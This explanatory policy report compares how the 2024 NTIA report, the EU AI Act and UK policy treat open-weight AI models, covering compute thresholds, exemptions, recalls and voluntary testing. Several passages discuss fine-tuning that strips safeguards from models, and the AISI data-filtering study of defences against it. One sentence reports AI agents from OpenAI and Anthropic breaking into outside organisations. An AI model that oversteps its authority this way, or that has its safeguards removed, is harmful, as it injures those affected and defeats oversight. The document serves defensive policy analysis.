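# Open-Weight AI Models: The NTIA Report Compared with the EU AI Act and UK Policy

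## What the NTIA report recommended and what US policy did next

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are numbers that the developer sets during training by running an enormous amount of data through the model and adjusting them until its outputs improve. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers, where customers send prompts and get answers. An open-source model comes under a licence that lets anyone freely use, study, modify and share it, though people dispute how much its developer must publish beyond the weights.

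Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own hardware, so a hospital or a bank doesn't have to send its data to anyone. They can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new data) for far less than it costs to train one from scratch. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a neglected language, but it can also remove the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests. The developer can't see this or recall the weights. A hosting site can delete its copy, but people who already have the file can pass it on. Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

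A government that wants to act before a model is released has to decide in advance which models to examine. A common first filter is the amount of computation used in training, which roughly measures a model's scale but is a less reliable measure of its danger. Training computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on the kind of number computers use for decimals. A standard rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

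### The mandate and the definition

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) is the Commerce Department agency that advises the US president on telecommunications and internet policy. It addressed irreversible release in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The report responded to Section 4.6 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which directed the Commerce Secretary to consult the public on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights and to recommend policy. NTIA asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, held two public events and published the report in July.

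The order, which the Federal Register printed as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and applies across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks, which are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Safeguards do not exempt a model from the definition, which is important for open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards.

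A separate provision, section 4.2, used a computing power threshold instead. It directed the Commerce Secretary to require companies to report on the training, security and safety testing of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

NTIA was dissatisfied with the parameter threshold in the definition it had to use. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, fell below the threshold but outperformed the older Llama 2 70B, which met it, on several benchmarks. Some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters, and people can make deepfake videos on a personal computer.

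### What counts as a marginal risk

Almost any harm that someone could do with an open-weight model, someone could also attempt with a closed model or a search engine. NTIA therefore confined itself to marginal risk, the risk that open weights add, and set three conditions. (It applied the same three to benefits.)

1. The risk must be greater with open weights than with the same kind of model kept closed.
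2. It must be greater than the risk from other technologies, and from AI models too small to meet the definition.
3. It must go beyond what models already released make possible. This condition applies mainly to proposals to restrict weights, because a restriction can do little about files already in circulation.

The conditions are hard to meet. In July 2024, NTIA judged that no model, open or closed, gave a would-be weapon maker more help than information already on the internet, so weapons risk did not meet the second condition then. AI-generated sexual abuse imagery is already causing harm, but people make it with open-weight models well under 10 billion parameters, so restricting only the large ones would not stop it.

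Most commenters accepted the framework. Under its third condition, however, each release raises the baseline against which officials judge the next, so a series of releases could each pass while the total risk grew. NTIA partly addressed this problem by warning that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

### Restrict, monitor or promote

NTIA considered three policies. The first was to restrict the release of weights through a ban, export controls, licensing, or a staged release in which access widens as evidence comes in. Supporters argued that restriction would make biological weapons harder to design and deny rival countries a free base to build on. NTIA weighed these arguments against the loss of outside scrutiny, slower safety research, and the chance that investment and talent would move abroad. The risk would also remain if other countries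 kept releasing comparable models. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software.

At the other end, the government could accept openness or actively promote it with subsidies, procurement rules or regulatory support. This would burden developers least and give small firms and academics more resources. NTIA objected that this approach would leave officials less able to understand the risks as they developed or prepare for them.

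NTIA chose a middle course, recommending that the government monitor open-weight models and build the capacity to act. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. A ban would also have cut off much of the evidence needed to decide, since outside researchers learn about models by working on their weights. NTIA conceded that monitoring has drawbacks. Agencies would need money and specialist staff, companies would face disclosure duties that burden small firms most, and a poorly run programme could spend a lot without reducing risk much.

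Timing matters heavily in the recommendation to wait for evidence, because a release of weights can't be undone. The recommendation's value therefore depends on how well the government can foresee a dangerous capability before an open-weight model has it.

### Three steps and a runway

NTIA's *Recommendations* chapter begins with collecting evidence. The government should encourage audits of advanced models and, where it has the authority, compel them. Closed models take priority because the best ones' current capabilities are a good indication of what open-weight models will do later. NTIA also wanted criteria for deciding which models should be tested before their weights are released, with results made public as far as possible. Officials would keep a portfolio of risk cases, including unlikely ones. Each case would have one or more leading indicators, a threshold for each, and a set of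 responses to consider once a threshold is crossed.

The next step is evaluation, which centers on what NTIA called the policymaking runway, the time between a capability appearing in leading closed models and in open-weight ones. If a closed model first writes working cyberattacks in January and an open-weight model matches it in September, officials have eight months to notice, decide and act. After September, restricting weights can do little about that capability. NTIA expected the gap to last months or years and wanted the government to measure it continuously. Training compute, measured in FLOP, could initially identify models that deserve a closer look. But any fixed threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve, so the agency listed ten factors to weigh, including the training data, the number of people who use the model and its tested performance on particular tasks.

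The last step is action, for which NTIA left the government several options. If risks crossed their thresholds and substantially outweighed the benefits, the government could require a licence before certain classes of model are released, forbid sharing weights while allowing access to a hosted version, or require platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites. In the extreme case, it could bar a model from public distribution. NTIA thought existing statutes such as the Export Administration Act might give the government these powers, or that Congress could grant them, but the report did not examine the legal question in detail. NTIA also stressed measures that don't restrict weights, from better phishing filters to controls on physical materials.

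The appendix gives an example of how thresholds and responses might fit together, using the risk that AI helps a domestic attacker make a weapon. Its grid covers how much expertise a person needs with the model's help, from a specialised doctorate down to the knowledge of an average adult, and where that person can get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier down to a local shop.

For example, testers might find that someone with a specialised master's degree can now make the weapon with materials from a specialty supplier whose sales carry no legal restrictions. The entry for that combination of expertise and materials is "1 or 2". Option 1 is to restrict open weights, and access to closed models, for specific classes of model. Option 2 is to restrict the materials. The responsible agency would choose between them or recommend neither.

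In neighbouring entries of the grid, light regulation of the supplier, such as tracking purchases, still gives "1 or 2", but heavy regulation, with licensed buyers and sellers, gives 0, which means do nothing. Strict control of the materials could therefore make action on the weights unnecessary. But if the model improves until a hobbyist or a person with a bachelor's degree can make the weapon, heavy regulation of the supplier is no longer enough, and the grid's only remaining option is to restrict models. NTIA stated that the grid is illustrative. Real thresholds would have to come from experts in each kind of weapon.

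NTIA acknowledged that the federal government did not then have the capacity to monitor many of the risks from foundation models or respond to them effectively. It also warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after a model with the dangerous capability had been released, because most research is on models that developers have already released. The programme was meant to fix both problems, and it needed an institution to run it.

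### What followed in Washington

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had commissioned the NTIA report, on 20 January 2025, less than six months after the report came out. This removed the basis for the 10^26 reporting requirement. NTIA's recommendations were only advice, so there was nothing in them to repeal.

The new administration set out its position in July 2025 in its AI Action Plan. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's summary, places the plan's three pillars within a strategy for winning an "AI race". Under the first pillar, on innovation, the White House treated open models as a strategic asset. It left the decision to release weights to developers, told federal agencies to create a supportive environment for open models, and gave NTIA the job of helping small and medium-sized businesses adopt them. This was close to the promotional policy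 that NTIA had considered but not recommended a year earlier. The plan also assigned evaluations of frontier models for national-security risks to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body known until June 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute.

Pre-release testing returned to US policy on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before the models go to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously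 Shelved AI Executive Order*.

The order does not mention open weights, but it states that nothing in its testing section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for the release of AI models. Read strictly, that clause limits only the order itself and leaves export-control law unchanged. Since 2018, that law has rested mainly on the Export Control Reform Act, not on the older statute that NTIA named. As a statement of policy, the clause clearly signals that the administration did not want the licensing power that NTIA had left open as an option.

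The framework that put the order into practice exempted open models. The White House briefed companies on the framework on 4 August 2026. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said the framework would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open-weight models made by US companies. According to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026), a Chinese state news agency's digest of US press reports, companies are asked to submit only closed US models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities, and an exempt open-weight model might still face review later if its capabilities jumped.

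All of this rests on unnamed sources, because the framework is secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in November the administration refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview of the text, and that a coalition from left and right wanted it published.

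If the reports are right, the exemption departs from NTIA's advice to test some models before their weights are released. The case for such testing is strongest for open weights, because the developer of a closed model that turns out to be dangerous can still patch or withdraw it. But NTIA also wanted closed models tested as an early warning of what open ones would soon be able to do. The framework could provide that warning for cyberattack skills, as long as open models trail closed ones and somebody uses the results for this purpose.

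### Who took up the monitoring

CAISI took up part of it, publishing an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in the autumn of 2025. In July 2026, it and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a complete working attack. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading US models. Such comparisons can help estimate a policymaking runway. But the assessment appeared on 23 July, and Moonshot had already been promoting the model at a Shanghai conference six days earlier, which is roughly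 the kind of delay NTIA had worried about.

There is little sign that any agency is responsible for the rest of the programme. None appears to have published a portfolio of risk cases, or indicators with thresholds and planned responses. The nearest equivalent is the NSA's classified threshold, which covers only cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises that arrangement because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check.

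CAISI's position has also shifted. At the end of September 2026, Trump issued an order renaming artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and at the same event technology executives signed a voluntary framework for regulating themselves (Leong, 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*). By November, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to an Associated Press story carried by PBS News (*AP sources*, 2026), officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

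## How the EU AI Act treats open models

US policy on open models relies on executive orders and voluntary cooperation, but the European Union has put its rules in a statute, the AI Act. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and since 2 August 2025 it has imposed duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models. These models can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build them into many products. A provider is the person or company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office.

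The EU AI Act exempts open models from some duties, unless they are among the most capable. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the rules. The guidelines don't bind providers, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A provider can work out which duties it has by applying three tests in order.

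### Is it a general-purpose model?

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model sets no compute threshold, so the Commission added one. It normally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion weights on a large dataset. The 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is 63 times the threshold.

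The 10^23 FLOP threshold has exceptions. A model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the category even at 10^24 FLOP because its range of tasks is too narrow, and an unusually versatile model could fall inside it with less than 10^23.

A developer who uploads a model to a public repository in the course of a commercial activity has put it on the market, even if the download is free. The developer, not the site hosting the file, is the provider, even if the developer is outside the EU. A developer can avoid this role by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the provider.

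### Is it free and open-source?

To qualify for the exemption, a model must have a free and open-source licence and public information about its architecture and use, as well as public weights. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the wording as it stood in July 2026.

The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence fails if it limits people to research or non-commercial use, or if it requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of monthly users. A provider may ask for credit and require people to share modified versions on the same terms. It may also verify users' identities for security reasons, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country. The Commission also accepts clauses that forbid particular dangerous uses, if the clauses are proportionate and based on objective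 criteria.

Charging for a model disqualifies it from the exemption, which is meant for models that others can freely build on. The Commission counts as charging a dual licence that is free for academics and paid for businesses, a compulsory support contract, and offering the model only on the provider's own website behind a paywall or alongside paid advertisements. Collecting users' personal data also counts, unless the provider uses the data only to keep the model secure. Optional paid services are allowed, including premium versions with extra features. A company could apparently publish its weights and still earn money by hosting the model for customers who don't want to run it themselves.

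The usage information must cover the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what someone needs to build it into a product. The provider doesn't have to publish the training data or training code.

### Does it carry systemic risk?

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. A model falls into this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

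Providers must count the computation used for the main training run, for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic training data, including samples they later discarded. They can leave out exploratory research and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs they used to teach a smaller one (distillation). The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Developers allocate their computing power in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate how much they will use before the main training run starts. The notice can therefore arrive months before the release, but the provider doesn't need the Commission's approval to publish the weights.

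A provider can use the notification to argue that its model is not among the most advanced, with evidence such as benchmark results, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. This option could help open-weight developers, because the standard rises as the best models improve, and open models have usually trailed closed ones. Good safeguards don't support the argument, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage systemic risk, so a model that needs them still counts as a systemic-risk model.

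The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria, in Annex XIII, include the number of weights, the training data, benchmark results and the model's reach. The Act presumes a large reach once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. That figure will be hard to apply to open weights, which people can often download without registering. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

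### What each provider owes

The results of the tests combine as follows.

| Duty | Closed model, or open weights under a restrictive licence | Qualifying open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for developers who build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Authorised representative in the EU (non-EU providers only) | Yes | No | Yes |
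| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | No | No | Yes |

The exemption lifts three duties, all administrative. Developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary because, as Recital 104 of the Act explains, an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law.

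The last four duties come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. Their wording is the same for open and closed models, but they work differently in practice. The Commission expects providers to assess and mitigate risks throughout a model's life. Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, however, so the provider of an open-weight model has to do nearly all of its mitigation beforehand, for instance by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. It also can't see how people use the model, so it will often learn of a serious incident from somebody else.

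The cybersecurity requirement suits open-weight models least well, because its main purpose is to prevent the theft of weights that the developer intends to give away. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts delivered in July 2025, resolves this by committing signatories to protect a model's weights only until they publish them.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A provider can demonstrate compliance by following the Code, and the Commission then mainly checks whether the provider keeps to it. A provider that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it meets the same duties, and can expect more requests for information. A qualifying open-source developer without a systemic-risk model needs only the copyright chapter. Among open-weight developers, Mistral AI signed the Code, while Meta refused.

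### Open-source systems

The Act also has a separate exemption for AI systems, in Article 2(12). A system is a finished application, such as a chatbot with its interface, and a model is one component of it. The Act doesn't apply at all to a system released under a free and open-source licence, unless the system is high-risk, banned by the Act, or subject to transparency duties. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants, and the transparency duties include telling people when they are talking to a chatbot. This exemption is broader than the one for models, but it doesn't cover many of the systems that regulators care about.

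Recent amendments have changed these exceptions more than the rules for models. The Digital Omnibus, a package the EU adopted in 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2027 and 2028. It also banned systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, with effect from December 2026 according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. An open-source "nudification" app therefore can't rely on Article 2(12). The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no change to Article 51 or Article 53, so the 10^25 threshold and the open-source exemption for models remain as first enacted.

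### When a modifier becomes a provider

Anyone can fine-tune an open model, but the Commission considers them a provider in their own right only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator it uses is whether the modification took more than a third of the original training computation, or about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP for the model with 70 billion weights. The Commission's *General FAQ* predicts that most fine-tuning will stay below this limit.

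Modifiers who can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model's training took use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other. This substitute can be far stricter. For the same 70-billion-weight model, a modifier who doesn't know the training total would become a provider after using a sixty-third as much computation as one who does.

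A company that becomes a new provider by modifying a model has to document only the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary cover only the data it added. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties.

The one-third threshold doesn't cover the modification that worries people most about open weights, which is the removal of a model's safeguards. This takes a tiny fraction of the original computation, so whoever does it will normally stay below the limit, even if the resulting model is much more dangerous. The Commission defended the one-third figure partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications change the risk. That reasoning suggests that the original provider should foresee the effects of small modifications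 and include the removal of safeguards in its risk assessment before release.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, require a provider to change its practices, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

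Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run as part of that model's lifecycle, so if the provider fine-tuned an older model in 2026, the new version should keep the 2027 deadline. Providers don't have to retrain older models where that would be impossible or disproportionately costly, but they must disclose and justify any resulting gaps.

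The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reported that more than 30 providers received requests, mostly companies not yet in informal contact with the office. The questions covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency. The copyright questions went especially to companies that had not published a training summary, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Open-source providers must also publish that summary, so they could easily receive these questions.

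The best-known cases so far involve the developers of the leading closed models. In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office had questioned both companies after their AI agents broke into outside organisations. None of these accounts mentions a request about an open-weight model, and no fine, restriction or recall involving one appears to be public. The office also has limited capacity. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July.

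### Recalling a model that people have copied

The European Commission's strongest power under the AI Act is in Article 93, which allows it to ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine. A Commission spokesman raised the possibility of recalls on 11 September 2026, when a journalist asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents.

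A closed model's provider can comply by switching off access, while an open-weight model's provider can delete the files from its own pages, ask hosting sites to remove theirs, stop issuing updates and shut down any version it hosts. The Act defines a recall only for AI systems, as a measure to return the system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. A provider cannot do any of these to a file on someone else's computer.

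A recall could still have some effect. Businesses that sell products built on the model have to follow the Act's rules for AI systems, and most would probably drop a model the Commission had declared dangerous. European hosting companies would have similar reasons to remove it. But someone who wants to use the model for a cyberattack can keep running a private copy, so a recall would be least effective against the most dangerous users. For open weights, the Commission's best opportunity is to talk to the provider between the notification and the release, while nobody else has the model.

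### The dispute over what counts as open source

Critics often say the Act rewards models that are only partly open. A provider can qualify for the Act's open-source exemptions without releasing its training data or training code. Outsiders can run and modify such a model, but they can't reproduce it or inspect the data it was trained on.

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more than the Commission does. Its Open Source AI Definition of October 2024 requires the weights, the code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. People must also be free to use the system for any purpose, which would rule out the safety clauses that the Commission accepts. The Commission is stricter about price, because the Initiative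 has always allowed people to sell open-source software.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines address part of the criticism. A company can't claim the exemption if it restricts who may use its model, even if it publishes the weights and calls them open source. The Commission can argue that the exemption was never meant to cover training data, since every provider must still publish a summary of it. But that summary is much less than the Open Source Initiative requires, and the guidelines don't require companies to release training code.

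The Commission's case is weakest on technical documentation. The Act exempts open models from documentation because it presumes that a model is highly transparent if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. That presumption is reasonable for companies that want to build on the model, since they can read the usage information and test the model directly. But the AI Office's documentation covers how the developer trained and tested the model and how much computation and energy it used, and nobody can work out those facts from the weights. Below the systemic-risk threshold, the office may therefore know less about an open model than about a closed one of the same size. The exemption also gives developers no reason to publish their training code and data, because doing so brings no further relief from the Act's duties.

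## How the UK government treats open models

The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. A developer who publishes a model's weights in Britain doesn't have to notify anyone, document the model for a regulator or test it first, however much computation the training took. General laws, such as those on copyright, data protection and crime, still apply. Beyond these laws, the government relies on voluntary testing by its AI Security Institute (AISI) and gives open-source developers modest help. Parliamentary committees have proposed much more, but ministers can reject their recommendations.

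### The bill that Labour promised

In February 2024, the Conservative government published its response to the consultation on its 2023 AI white paper, which had left AI to existing regulators in their own fields. Ministers wrote that open release had, on the whole, been good for innovation, transparency and accountability. They also saw growing agreement on the need to explore testing the most powerful systems before deployment, including those that developers planned to release openly. They suggested that the results could affect how a developer released a model. They expected every country to need AI legislation eventually but didn't propose any yet.

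The Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords (2024) published its report on large language models in the same month, with a chapter on open and closed models. The committee thought that open models widened access and competition but could let dangerous capabilities spread uncontrollably, and that closed models were easier to control but concentrated power in a few companies. In its recommendations, as reproduced by the law firm Burges Salmon, it warned that the open and closed camps were each seeking rules in their own favour and advised treating both sides' arguments with care. It considered a ban on open models disproportionate and probably ineffective. It asked AISI to develop ways of tracking models after release, and to review how far developers of some types of model could safely publish their weights and training data.

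Before the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with the new US administration. It still hadn't appeared in November 2026, when the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the UK had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI.

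As worded, the promise would have covered an open-weight developer only if it was among the handful, as Meta arguably was in 2024. It wouldn't have covered the many people who modify models after release.

### Help for open-source developers

In June 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told an industry summit in London that the government wanted Britain to be the home of open-source AI. He said the best tools "won't be built behind closed doors by a handful of companies". Computer Weekly's *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* describes the programme he announced. The main scheme is the Open-Source AI Builder Fund, which offers £500,000 worth of time on the government's AI Research Resource, or 160,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips that train and run most AI models. Winners of a Nvidia-supported government hackathon can get mentoring from the government's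 in-house AI team. A fellowship scheme brings in university researchers to build open-source tools for public services, and ten developers under 30 sit on a board that Narayan chairs.

The sums are small for AI. If the processors are comparable to Nvidia's H100 and each does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the whole fund would provide roughly 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP. That much compute, all used to train a single model, would just about reach the level at which the EU starts to call a model general-purpose, and is about 2 per cent of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The money is for turning prototypes into public tools, and many of those tools will probably run on open-weight models that American or Chinese companies trained.

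The government can promote open-source AI and worry about open weights without much contradiction because the developers it subsidises aren't building the models that worry it. The two policies would conflict more if ministers wrote safety rules that also covered small developers, or if British tools came to depend on a foreign model that AISI considered dangerous.

### Testing by consent

AISI, founded in 2023, has more than 100 technical specialists, but it has no legal power to make companies hand over a model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

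AISI needs the company's cooperation to evaluate a closed model, both before and after release. Once an open-weight model is released, AISI can download it, remove its safeguards to test what it can do without them, and study its internal workings without the developer's permission. AISI needs the developer's help only before release, but that is also the only time when a bad test result could keep the weights from spreading.

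Developers give AISI access to their models voluntarily, and ministers have had to work to keep that access. In his statement to Parliament on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said that the government had spent the previous few weeks working with the AI companies and the US government to retain AISI's access to the most powerful models before release. The only model he named, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, is closed, and he didn't mention any arrangement with an open-weight developer.

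AISI has also worked on making weights safer to publish. Most safeguards come late in training, when the developer teaches a nearly finished model to refuse dangerous requests. The dangerous knowledge stays in the weights, so a little fine-tuning can make it accessible again. In August 2025, researchers from AISI, the University of Oxford and the nonprofit EleutherAI published *Deep Ignorance*, a test of whether developers could keep the knowledge out from the start. The researchers used a keyword filter to find training documents that might contain dangerous biology, and a small language model to select which of those to discard. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the remaining data.

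To test the result, the researchers fine-tuned their models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, over ten times more than models with the usual late-stage safeguards. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated tests, and the filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that it is given, for instance through a search tool. The models were also very small by 2026 standards. Filtering probably works better for facts than for skills. A developer can leave out papers on how to make a virus more dangerous, but much of the text that trains a model to find software flaws also trains it to fix them. AISI can only recommend filtering, even where it works.

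### Narayan's speech and the cyber security bill

In September 2026, Narayan wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

Narayan (2026) addressed open models directly in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, the day of his statement to Parliament. He said that increasingly capable models were being distributed openly and that they "make it impossible to be an isolated island". He used this point to explain why AI would be a central focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He also promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but did not say whether that included open release.

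The most concrete measures he announced that day were defensive. Government teams had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 participating departments, and he extended the programme. Repairing a flaw protects against attackers using either a closed model or a private copy of an open one, so this is one of the few policies that works as well after a model's release as before it.

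Narayan also said he was considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services such as energy, health and drinking water. The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment's stated purpose is to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation would set out the details after consultation with industry.

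Smith (2026) reads the clause much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece for UnHerd. Smith argues that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require developers to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. Both accounts could be right, since a clause with a modest purpose can still give ministers wide powers. How ministers use those powers will depend on the secondary legislation.

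Smith thinks the clause could cover the developers of open-weight models. If an energy company builds on such a model, the developer could count as one of its critical suppliers, which the bill allows regulators to designate and supervise. That is plausible if the developer also sells the energy company a hosted version, but less clear if it only posted the weights on a public site. As introduced in November 2025, the bill required a critical supplier to provide goods or services directly to the regulated company and to rely on its own computer systems to do so. If an engineer at the energy company downloaded the weights, the developer may have had no contact with the company, and a failure of the developer's systems wouldn't affect the downloaded copy. Unless the amendment loosens those conditions, the power would apply more readily to developers of closed models than to developers of open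 ones.

Regulation through critical suppliers also starts late, because a regulator can get involved only once an essential service depends on a model. By then, an open model's weights are already public.

The clause wasn't yet law in late November. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) described the bill as still going through Parliament.

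### What the committees want

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry on 13 October, the day after Narayan's speech. The committee recorded in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that it heard first from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then from representatives of those two companies, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally from AISI and government officials. No Chinese developer was on the panel, although the committee later singled out Chinese open-weight models as easy to adopt, cheap and difficult to control after release.

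*Guardrails for growth*, which the committee published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the UK's safety framework. One is "insufficient safeguards for irreversible release", and the committee devotes a section to strengthening them. This part of the report is the most relevant to open models because publishing weights is the clearest case of an irreversible release.

To close several of the other gaps, the committee wants the government to have a statutory right of access to models and a power to restrict or halt their deployment. Once a model's weights are released, however, these powers would have the same limits as an EU recall. To protect anyone from a dangerous open-weight model, the government would need access to the model, evidence about its safety and the power to block its release, all before the weights are out. That is close to the licensing that NTIA left open as an option in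 2024, and well beyond anything the British government has proposed.

The committee acknowledged that companies in the US and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models, both open and closed. It didn't claim that domestic law would be enough, and suggested combining targeted legislation with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

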